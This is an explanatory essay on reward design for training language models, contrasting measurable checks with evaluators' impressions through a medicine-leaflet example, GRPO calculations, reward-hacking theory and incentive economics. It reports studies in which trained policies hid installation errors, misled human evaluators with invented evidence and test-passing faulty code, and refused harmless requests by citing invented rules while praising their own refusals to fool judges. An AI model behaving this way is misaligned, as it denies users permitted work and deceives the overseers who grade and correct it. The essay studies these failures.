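# Measurability in Reward Design: When a Reward Should Not Rest on an Evaluator's Impression

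## How a reward trains a model, and what the rule says

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, and developers usually then train it to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning comes after these stages and does not need example answers. The model writes its own answers, each answer receives a numerical score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reward design means deciding what that score should depend on.

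The choice matters because a developer's wishes affect this stage of training only through the score. One rule is that the score should be based on measurable things, not on an evaluator's impression of qualities that nobody can measure. The rule has a strong record in mathematics and programming, but it is contested elsewhere because much of what readers value in a text is hard to measure.

For example, a model might rewrite manufacturers' medicine leaflets, including their doses, warnings and interactions, for readers without medical training. The rewrite should keep every fact that a patient's safety depends on and be easy to understand. Ideally, it should also be well written.

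### From a score to a change in behaviour

The model being trained is called the *policy*. It receives a prompt, here the original leaflet with an instruction to rewrite it, and writes several outputs, called *rollouts*. The rollouts differ because the policy picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random. A *grader* gives each rollout a number, the *reward*. An update then adjusts the policy's parameters to make the tokens in the better-scoring rollouts more probable, and the cycle repeats with new prompts.

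The cycle runs many times. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes a run in which each step used 32 questions and the policy wrote 16 answers to each. Over 10,400 steps, that is more than five million scored answers, far more than a team could practically read.

DeepSeek's training algorithm was GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It compares the rollouts for one prompt with each other. If a group of $G$ rollouts has rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, then rollout $i$ receives the *advantage*

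$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread around their mean. A positive advantage makes a rollout more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose the policy writes four versions of a leaflet and the grader gives them 6, 6, 6 and 8 out of ten. The mean is 6.5. Three versions lie 0.5 below it and the last lies 1.5 above it, so the average squared distance is 0.75 and the standard deviation is its square root, 0.87. Dividing each version's distance from the mean by the standard deviation gives the first three an advantage of −0.58 each and the last an advantage of +1.73.

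Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage. The update therefore raises the probability of the whole fourth leaflet, from the dosage table to the closing line, and the calculation does not record why the leaflet scored 8. It may have explained the maximum dose better than the others did, or opened with the kind of reassuring sentence this grader tends to mark up, or received an 8 that would have been a 6 on a second reading. Over many groups, the chance effects tend to cancel, and training reinforces whatever consistently accompanies higher scores, whether or not the developer wanted it. GRPO limits how far one update can move the policy and penalizes drift from a reference model, but these measures restrain the size of the change and do not correct a misplaced score.

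Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify noise when a grader uses a fine scale inconsistently. Had the scores been 6, 6, 6 and 6.1, the advantages would again have been −0.58 and +1.73, so a difference of a tenth of a point, which may be only noise, affects training as much as a difference of two points. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the same bias for answers graded right or wrong. It explains that the formula gives extra weight to questions the policy nearly always gets right or wrong. One correct answer among sixteen has an advantage of 3.87, while each of eight correct answers among sixteen has an advantage of 1. If all the scores in a group are equal, the policy learns nothing from comparing them.

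### What can produce the score

The algorithm accepts numbers from any source. The simplest grader is a *check*, a program that always returns the same result for the same output. For the leaflet, a check could confirm that every dose in the original appears in the rewrite with its unit.

A person can also be the grader. For the leaflet, a pharmacist could read two rewrites and say which is better. People are too slow to score millions of rollouts, so developers collect a limited number of these choices and train a *reward model* to predict them. Another model can also make the choices. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a reward model for the helpfulness of general answers, built from 66,000 pairs of answers in which an earlier DeepSeek model had judged which answer was better.

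A *judge*, which some papers call a verifier, is a language model that does the grading itself. For instance, a developer might ask it to mark each leaflet out of ten for clarity. A *rubric* is a written list of weighted criteria, each graded separately. A leaflet might earn three points for giving the maximum daily dose and two for explaining what to do after a missed one. A rubric always needs a check, a person or a judge to determine whether the leaflet meets each criterion. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers use rubrics because many language tasks have no single answer that a program could look up. Developers usually add up the points to get a single reward.

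A consistent check can still be wrong. A program that compares final answers in mathematics may reject a correct answer because of its notation, or accept a wrong one that happens to match. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat every automatic grader as having two error rates, one for wrong answers it accepts (the *false-positive rate*) and one for correct answers it rejects, and derive corrections to the training update for each.

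### Proxies and reward hacking

A grader seldom scores exactly what the developer wants. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes this difference with two functions. The ground-truth reward $r_G$ measures exactly how good an output is, but in many cases nobody can write it down. Training therefore uses a *proxy*, $r_P$, and updates the model to raise the expected value of $r_P$, in the hope that $r_G$ will rise with it.

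*Reward hacking* occurs when the score goes up while the quality it is meant to measure stays the same or gets worse. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because if rollouts with some irrelevant feature score higher, the update makes that feature more common.

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a language model for Indian languages, describes two problems that arose when the developers trained a judge to compare answers for helpfulness and then trained the policy against it. On tasks that called for English output, the share of answers in the requested script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, and the policy often copied the Indian-language source text. The policy also writes hidden reasoning before its answer. The judge did not receive this text, so the length of the reasoning drifted. When the developers rewarded the shortest reasoning, the average length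 fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's score improved. They settled on a penalty that applies only above a generous limit.

In the first case, judgement failed as a reward. The second case shows that measurability is not enough either, since the character count was exact but a poor proxy for economical reasoning.

### The rule in two strengths

An *impression* here is an evaluator's overall sense of how good an output is, without stated evidence. A quality is *measurable* if independent graders with the same evidence agree about it, if the score tracks it, and if the score still tracks it when a model is trained to raise the score. The character count failed the last condition.

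In its strict form, the rule excludes from the reward anything that cannot meet this standard. A strict reward for the leaflet would cover the doses and warnings, and perhaps whether lay readers can answer questions about the text, but not whether it is well written. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, lists the removal of subjectivity among the advantages of replacing human preferences with programmatic checks. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents the training of an open family of language models, provides some experimental support. It compared a reward from a check alone with the same reward plus a reward model's score, on grade-school mathematics problems. The check alone did better, and the added score seemed mostly to introduce noise. But these problems had known answers, and a reward model has the least to contribute in such cases. The policy had also already been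 through preference training, so evaluators' judgements had still shaped the model despite the strict reward.

The weaker form of the rule allows judgement as long as no part of the reward rests on an impression alone. A judge could decide whether the leaflet tells the reader what to do after a missed dose if it can point to the sentence that does so, but it could not give the leaflet an 8 just because the text reads well. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this difference in medicine and science in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Their best rubric-based reward outperformed judges that gave a single overall rating, by a relative margin of up to 31% on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

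It is less clear whether a little measurement is enough to keep a judge's scores reliable. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward came from a language model's answers to questions about each output. On tasks with checkable answers, this worked about as well as training on correct labels, until prolonged training produced outputs that the evaluator wrongly rewarded. Adding a few correct labels then stabilised training. For the Indian-language model, a 70:30 mix of prompts scored by the judge and prompts scored by a check reportedly also failed. But in such a mix, the reward on the judged prompts still depends entirely on the judge, which even the weaker form of the rule would forbid.

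### Where the rule comes from

The oldest source is a 1975 article on monetary policy, in which the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once somebody uses them for control. The familiar wording of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is a later generalisation.

Goodhart's law supports requiring that a score keep tracking the quality it measures when a model is trained to raise it. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) describes how automatic scores failed to do this in the 2010s, when researchers trained translation and summarisation systems on the number of words an output shared with a reference text. The training led to disfluent text that scored well. The law's warning about measures is not a reason to reject the rule's call for more of them, because an impression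 also becomes a measure once it is turned into a number in a training run, and usually nobody has tested whether it keeps tracking quality.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and game-playing systems with a reward function fitted to people's choices between pairs of short clips. In a well-known case, described in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers still relied on human evaluators, but added thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

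The same experiments also gave some support for relying on human judgement. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took one person less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick by hand, and they judged the resulting backflip much less elegant.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei asked which tasks lend themselves to training. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He names five conditions: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result correlates tightly with quality, and solutions can be ranked rather than just passed or failed. Preparation can make a task easier to verify, as when an answer key makes a hard problem trivial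 to mark. For the leaflet, the manufacturer's text partly serves as that key. Wei's main evidence is that AI has so far solved most benchmarks that people proposed, nearly all of them easy to verify. He adds that a benchmark without the first four conditions would struggle to become popular, which weakens the inference because the hard-to-verify tasks were mostly never counted. The law is also a forecast about what will be easy to train, and concluding that everything else should stay out of the reward requires a further step.

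The rule gained its present standing through practical success. *Tulu 3* introduced the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, for training in which a check decides whether the output is right. In its version, a correct answer earned 10 and anything else earned 0. The gains were modest, as the smaller model improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on the grade-school problems and its average over all benchmarks barely changed. *DeepSeek-R1* followed two months later. Its first model, R1-Zero, learned only from checks, which compared mathematics answers with known answers, ran code against test cases, and included a small check on format. Its accuracy on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had found them open to reward hacking in large runs.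 By December 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had called RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of training in a review of the year quoted by the blogger Simon Willison (2025).

R1-Zero's output was also hard to read. The model mixed English with Chinese in its reasoning and did less well at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek could measure the language mixing by the proportion of words in the target language, so it added that proportion to the reward, which slightly reduced performance. It found no such measure for helpfulness on general requests and went back to a reward model. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had seen that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

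## What happens when a model is trained on an evaluator's impression

When an evaluator gives a medicine leaflet 8 out of 10, accurate doses and a clear account of the side effects probably raised the score. A confident tone, neat headings and generous length may have raised it too, although none of them makes the leaflet safer. In ordinary writing, these cues often accompany quality because people who check their facts also tend to tidy their prose. An evaluator who relies on them will therefore usually be right. Training can break this link because the cues are often easier to change than the quality itself.

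### Polish against quality

Suppose an evaluator's impression follows the formula

$$\text{score} = \text{quality} + 0.5 \times \text{polish}$$

and a unit of effort adds either 0.2 to quality or 1 to polish. Effort here stands for the amount by which training changes the policy. Ten units spent on quality raise both quality and the score by 2. Ten units spent on polish raise the score by 5 and quality by 0. Training therefore favours polish.

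This evaluator could honestly say that they care twice as much about quality as about polish. But the outcome of training depends on each feature's weight multiplied by how easily the feature changes. That product is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for polish and 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 for quality, so training favors polish. It would favor quality only if the weight on polish fell below 0.2.

The example assumes that a leaflet can always take more polish. If it could take only four units, the other six would go to quality, which would rise by 1.2. An impression can therefore work tolerably well as a reward when its cues reach their limit early. It works less well when a cue lowers quality. If each unit of polish also removed 0.1 of quality, perhaps because a confident tone leaves no room for a caveat, ten units would still raise the score by 4 while quality fell by 1.

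### How rarely a proxy is safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the problem a formal definition. Write $J_P$ for the reward that a policy can expect from the proxy and $J_G$ for the true reward it can expect. The proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

$$J_P(\pi) < J_P(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_G(\pi) > J_G(\pi')$$

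Raising the proxy can lower the true reward only if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In the polish example, a policy that puts everything into quality and one that puts everything into polish form such a pair.

In one example, a cleaning robot's owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does.

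The protection disappears if the robot acts partly at random, as a language model does. A robot that cleans the attic on six days out of ten and does nothing else earns an average of 0.6 a day from the proxy and is worth 0.6 to its owner. Another robot cleans the attic on only five days out of ten but also cleans the kitchen every day. It earns 0.5 from the proxy and is worth 1.5 to its owner. The proxy therefore ranks the first robot higher, even though the second is worth more.

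Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all randomised policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it gives every policy the same reward or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy does each thing. Any other proxy has weights different enough that some small change in those frequencies raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy doesn't help. With a finite list of policies, however, there is often an unhackable proxy that is simpler than the true reward.

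The theorem doesn't favor checks over impressions, because it covers every imperfect proxy, including a program that compares doses. It also counts a proxy as hackable if the proxy reverses the correct order of a single pair of policies, however unlikely training is to reach them. Skalse and colleagues themselves call this definition arguably too strict. A hackable proxy may never lead to hacking in practice, so the case against impressions has to rest on how easily ordinary training reaches the bad policies.

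### What the evaluator does not see or know

A model can learn a bad policy when the evaluator sees only part of its work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of an assistant that installs software while the evaluator sees only a log. If an installation fails, the assistant can suppress the error message. An evaluator who finds no message about the package can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never attempted the installation. If the evaluator considers hiding unlikely enough, they rate a log with no message above one with an error, and training teaches the assistant to hide errors.

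In Lang and colleagues' model, the evaluator forms a belief about what happened from whatever is visible, and prefers the output that seems better under that belief. Training then improves how good the work looks instead of how good it is. This can lead to two faults. In *deceptive inflation*, the policy's work looks better, and the evaluator overestimates it by more. In *overjustification*, the policy gets the evaluator to underestimate its work less, but the work itself gets worse. For instance, an evaluator who assumes that the assistant skipped any step it doesn't report will push it towards printing long logs that nobody wants to read.

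The paper proves that these faults are hard to avoid. If the same events always produce the same observations, a policy that looks best to the evaluator but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a policy that is really best but looks worse. The definitions of these faults refer only to the evaluator's errors, so the result does not require the policy to intend to deceive anyone.

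The leaflet has the same problem as the silent log. An evaluator who reads the rewrite without the manufacturer's text can't tell whether it has left out a drug interaction, and leaving one out makes the leaflet shorter and easier to read. Here the remedy is to give the evaluator the original. Lang and colleagues tried the more ambitious approach of building the evaluator's limited view into the learning method. In small simulated cases, this produced the best behaviour in three of the four where the ordinary method failed, though they attributed one of the three to luck. The method also requires knowing what the evaluator believes, and sometimes even that isn't enough, because two different true rewards would produce identical feedback. A program that checks the installation by trying to run the package doesn't need the log.

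Evaluators can also be wrong even when they see everything. Economists have studied this problem in firms, where a supervisor's opinion often determines pay. Prendergast (1993) showed in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* that subjective evaluation gives workers a reason to conform to the supervisor's opinion. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains the basic model. A boss has a rough estimate of some number, such as the best setting for a design, and an employee can work to obtain a better one. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can only pay the employee according to how close their two estimates are. Suppose the true number is 100 and the boss's estimate is 90. An employee who reports 100 earns less than one who reports 90, so an employee can earn more by finding out what the boss thinks than by working on the problem.

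The boss in this model wants the truth and does not enjoy flattery. The same problem could arise with a conscientious pharmacist who holds an outdated belief about missed doses. If the pharmacist's opinion is the only standard, the reward favours leaflets that repeat the mistake.

Prendergast concluded that a firm may do best to forgo incentive pay to keep its workers honest, which resembles the strict form of the rule on rewards. But Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that an optimally designed contract can secure both effort and truthful reports. The fault may therefore lie in a crude payment scheme rather than in subjective evaluation itself. Overcoming Bias also objects that real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions known, whereas a boss in the model should hide them until the employee has done the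 work. A grader in a training run has little chance of hiding its opinions, because the policy's update depends on thousands of its scores.

### The rise and fall of the true score

Measuring how much damage these incentives do requires knowing the true quality of many outputs, and human labels are expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore uses a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human evaluators. This "gold" model labelled pairs of outputs, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

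The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from where they started. Under reinforcement learning the gold score closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, so a proxy with a smaller $\beta$ allows more training before the true score turns down. Larger reward models did better in this respect, and so did those with more data, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons they hardly improved on chance. A penalty for moving away from the starting model only had the effect of stopping early. It did not improve the gold score that the policy had at any given distance.

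Random error in the proxy cannot easily explain the fall. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy equal to the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$. If both follow a normal distribution, each extra point of proxy score brings an expected gain in true reward of

$$\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

If the true score and the noise have equal variances, half of every apparent gain is real, so the true score rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. It could fall only if the noise had a different distribution or the proxy rewarded features that harm the output, as in the version of the polish example where polish reduces quality.

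*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. A curve of the same form fit these methods well. Correcting for length, a familiar cue, did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. Less capable models relied more heavily on length.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) uses a much larger gold model, with 70 billion parameters, and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. If $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data and $K$ is the divergence that the developer allows, performance grows roughly as

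$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

Once $\log M$ is the smaller term, moving the policy further brings no benefit without more data. Doubling the attainable gain requires quadrupling $\log M$, so a developer with a thousand comparisons would need about a trillion.

The formula implies that more evidence about preferences always raises the ceiling, which is encouraging. But in all these experiments, the gold standard was another model or a stand-in for human preference. The experiments measure how far two graders diverge during training, and they don't show whether people would notice the decline.

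### People who approved wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran the experiment with people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct and earned more if they got it right.

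The researchers tried two reward models for this task. Training with one fitted to general chat preferences raised evaluators' approval of the policy's answers by 9.4 percentage points. Training with the other, fitted to people's evaluations of similar arguments, raised approval by 6.0 points. Correctness barely changed in either case. With the second reward model, the evaluators' false-positive rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, and their overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. The policy had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with internally consistent but false arguments.

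Nobody had designed the reward to produce a misleading model. The people whose evaluations went into the specialised reward model had no time limit, so careful labelling was not enough to prevent the problem. The evaluators who assessed the final answers were under time pressure, though, and would presumably have caught more errors given an hour. The policies and the method date from 2024, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems.

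In the programming half of the study, replacing a person with a program did not solve the problem. Ten students each had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. In a pilot study they had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the policy for passing the two simplest tests available. This reward was a real check, but it copied the evaluators' shortcut of running only a few simple tests. The policy learned to write faulty programs that passed simple tests and were harder to read. The students' approval rose by 14.3 points, again with little gain in correctness, and their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

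### A judge that reasons

Language models don't get tired and can read a long passage in seconds, so they are an obvious replacement for hurried human evaluators. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable these judges remain when a policy is trained against them. They followed Gao and colleagues' design but used current kinds of judge. The gold standard was OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which scored outputs from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to imitate these scores on about 164,000 examples.

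Some of the small judges gave only a score. Others, the reasoning judges, wrote out their reasoning before scoring. They had learned to do this from the gold-standard judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. Liu and colleagues then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters on general user requests, with the small judges' scores as the reward, and had the gold-standard judge score the policies' responses to a thousand new requests.

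With the non-reasoning judges, every policy ended up severely hacking its reward. Most reached the top score of 9 from the judge training them, while their scores from the gold-standard judge fell. With larger judges, the gold-standard scores peaked higher and fell later, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent the fall, and neither did a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold-standard score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

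The usual way of choosing a judge would not have predicted this. Before using the judges in training, Liu and colleagues measured their agreement with the gold-standard judge on a fixed set of 738 examples. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and is scaled here so that 100 means perfect agreement.

| Small judge | Agreement on the fixed set | Policy's result with the gold-standard judge |
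|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, without the gold judge's reasoning to imitate | 85.1 | reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, imitating the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | high score |
| 8B, reasoning, imitating the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | high score |

The judge with the highest agreement in this table still led to reward hacking, even though it had rubrics written by the gold-standard judge. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed by less than a point in agreement but had opposite results.

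A likely explanation is that the fixed set contained ordinary outputs from a range of existing models, so agreement on it was an average over typical cases. Training produces outputs that were not in the set and reinforces those the judge overrates. A judge may be right about nearly everything people normally write and still badly overrate one kind of output. That error hardly affects the average, but such outputs come to dominate the training run because they are rewarded.

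The high scores in the last two rows also resulted from a blind spot. Liu and colleagues read the outputs of the policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that it had stopped doing what users asked. It refused harmless requests, claimed that an invented rule forbade them, and added a favourable assessment of its own refusal. They found this strategy throughout the hundred examples they inspected. The gold-standard judge accepted the invented rule and gave high marks, even though its instructions included safeguards against manipulative outputs. Rewriting those instructions to target this specific pattern also failed.

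The deception also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The policy, trained from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, won 89.6% of the creative-writing comparisons, more than Google's far more capable Gemini 2.5 (85.2%), but only 39.1% of the comparisons on hard prompts. Another policy, trained against a judge that compared pairs of answers, won 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, again with manipulative outputs.

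Liu and colleagues conclude that a good small judge needs access to the gold-standard judge's reasoning. But their results may also mean that a small judge that imitates another judge's reasoning picks up its weaknesses, so that a policy that learns to fool the small judge also fools the large one. That would explain why policies trained against judges that didn't imitate this reasoning fooled only their own judge. It doesn't fully explain the success against GPT-4.1, which suggests that different language models share some weaknesses.

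### Whether stronger judges remove the problem

In the polish example, a better judge can remove the problem by lowering the weight on polish from 0.5 to 0.19, so that effort goes into quality. But real judges respond to many cues, and the weight on each must be low enough. Improving a judge's average accuracy doesn't guarantee this. If a judge stops rewarding polish but still gives a weight of 0.3 to confident refusals that are just as easy to produce, training will increase those refusals instead.

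The experiments mostly show that larger evaluators postpone the failure. Performance peaked later with larger reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and with larger non-reasoning judges in Liu and colleagues'. A judge much stronger than the policy isn't necessarily safe, since an 8-billion-parameter policy deceived a 120-billion-parameter judge. Newer judges might well recognise the invented rules, especially after training on examples of them. Liu and colleagues recommend this adversarial training, along with combining several judges. Their experiment can't show whether the policy would then find another weakness, and combining judges helps less if they share weaknesses.

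Delaying the decline may still be enough for a developer, because a run that ends before the true score starts to fall has benefited from the judge. DeepSeek kept its preference-based training short for this reason. To know when to stop, however, the developer needs another measure of quality that the policy has not learned to exploit, because the training judge's score keeps rising after the true score peaks. Liu and colleagues used a much larger judge for this purpose, but its scores were still rising when the policy was refusing to write essays, a problem they discovered by reading the outputs.

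## What is lost when only measurable qualities are rewarded

A reward that excludes an evaluator's impression also excludes any quality that only the impression captured. If a grader scores medicine leaflets on doses and warnings alone, a policy can earn full marks by packing them all into one dense paragraph that few patients will finish. According to the strongest arguments against the strict rule, adding a few more checks will not solve this problem. Most of these arguments come from economics, because employers have long had to decide how to pay people when they can measure only part of a job.

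### When a bonus drains the rest of the job

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to neglect whatever the tests missed, such as curiosity and good writing, and preferred a flat salary. The usual economic model gave a worker only one task, so it could not represent the critics' concern. Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the worker several tasks that compete for the same attention.

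Suppose a writer of medicine leaflets is happy to work eight hours a day for her salary and dislikes every minute beyond that. She spends $t_m$ hours on getting the doses right, which her employer can measure, and $t_u$ hours on making the text clear, which her employer can't measure. The day's work is worth $\sqrt{t_m \times t_u}$, so it is worth nothing if she spends no time on clarity. On a flat wage she doesn't mind how she divides the eight hours, so if her employer asks for an even split, she spends four hours on each task and the day's work is worth 4.

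The employer then adds a bonus for measured work. An hour spent on clarity now costs her an hour's bonus, so she spends the whole day on doses and the value falls to $\sqrt{8 \times 0} = 0$. This happens even if the bonus is a penny. A bigger bonus makes her stay later, but the leaflets are still worth nothing, and measuring the doses more accurately would not help. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a flat wage is best in cases like this one, where the worker does some work without a bonus, finds an hour on either task equally tiring, and produces nothing of value if she neglects the unmeasured task.

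When the tasks compete less directly, some bonus usually makes sense. Let $v_m$ and $v_u$ be the value to the employer of one more unit of measured and unmeasured work, and let $d$ be the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. If measurement is exact and the worker does some unmeasured work anyway, the best bonus per unit in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model is

$$b = v_m - d\,v_u$$

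If both kinds of work are worth 1 and $d$ is 0.3, the bonus should be 0.7. If unmeasured work is instead worth 3 and $d$ is 0.5, the bonus should be −0.5, so the employer should discourage the measured task. But $d$ is negative when the two tasks help each other. If both are worth 1 and $d$ is −0.2, the best bonus is 1.2, more than the measured work is worth by itself.

How strongly this argument counts against a reward made only of checks therefore depends on $d$. The qualities of a text can compete even though a language model doesn't get tired or run out of hours. A leaflet that repeats every warning in every section is more complete but harder to use. R1-Zero's gains in mathematics came with text that was hard to read, and some training on rubrics has made answers more complete but less accurate. In other cases, $d$ may well be negative. For example, a policy that learns to keep track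 of which dose belongs to which age group may also write clearer sentences about the doses.

In training, a flat wage corresponds to giving every rollout the same score, which leaves the policy unchanged. When the unmeasured quality is vital and easily displaced, the economic advice is therefore to skip reinforcement and keep the model as it was after imitating examples. This goes further than the strict rule, which would still reward the doses.

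Holmstrom and Milgrom also cite evidence from the fast-food industry. Franchise owners kept at least 90% of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no incentive pay, although the restaurants were otherwise very similar. In their model, the difference arises because a restaurant's long-term value is hard to measure and only an owner has a reason to protect it. This pattern fits the theory but may have other causes.

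### Rewards that leave something out

The leaflet writer had to give up clarity because her hours were limited. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies the same problem for any system that optimises an incomplete reward with limited resources. In the paper's model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world and wants more of each, but the reward includes only $J$ of them, with $J < L$. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the system could lower it and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute.

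Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of these four values, whose squares can add up to at most 100 because user attention is limited. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, and the designers reward only revenue and engagement.

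| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Reward | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimizing the reward helps at first, because the system starts with too little of the two rewarded attributes. After the best point, each further increase in the reward does more harm than good, and the designers end up worse off than they started. Both attributes are measured perfectly throughout, so measuring them better would not prevent the decline.

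The loss in this example is modest because the omitted attributes never fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem shows that the loss has no limit under two conditions. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Fully optimising any incomplete reward then reduces utility below any given level.

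Several of these conditions fail, at least in part, when a developer trains a language model. A policy's leaflets are usually far from the best it could write, so for a while their doses and clarity can improve together. Developers stop training long before optimisation is complete. The theorem also needs a reward that keeps rising with each attribute it includes, whereas the reward from a check that every dose is present stops rising once they all are. And some omitted qualities can't fall very far. Dull prose does limited harm, though an invented reassurance about an overdose could do a great deal. The theorem is better evidence of a tendency than of a coming disaster, and it also applies to rewards based on impressions, since evaluators overlook things too.

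*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that designers cannot solve the problem by listing everything they care about. It compares rewards with commercial contracts, which economists and legal scholars have long treated as unavoidably incomplete, and regards misspecified rewards as a fundamental problem, not merely the result of poor engineering. Human employees fill the gaps in their contracts with a sense of what their community considers wrong, and the paper concludes that AI systems will need to do the same. If so, a list of checks will never be enough on its own, however long it is. Written criteria do miss part of what readers agree they prefer.

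### Judgement as a correction

Firms often respond to a distorted measure by adding a supervisor's opinion. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) explains when this works. One of its examples of a distorted measure comes from the retailer Sears, which paid its car mechanics according to the profits from repairs that customers authorised. Mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary repairs, and Sears abolished the scheme in 1992.

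In their model, a worker's effort affects both a measured result and a real contribution to the firm, which no court could verify. Let $\mu$ be the strength of the effect on the measured result compared with the effect on the real contribution. It averages 1 but varies from day to day, and the worker knows its value before deciding how hard to work. If the real contribution is worth 1, the best bonus on the measured result alone is

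$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + \text{Var}(\mu)}$$

The bonus should be the full 1 when the measure has no variance, a half when the variance is 1, and a quarter when the variance is 3. The firm does better with weak incentives than with strong ones that often reward the wrong work.

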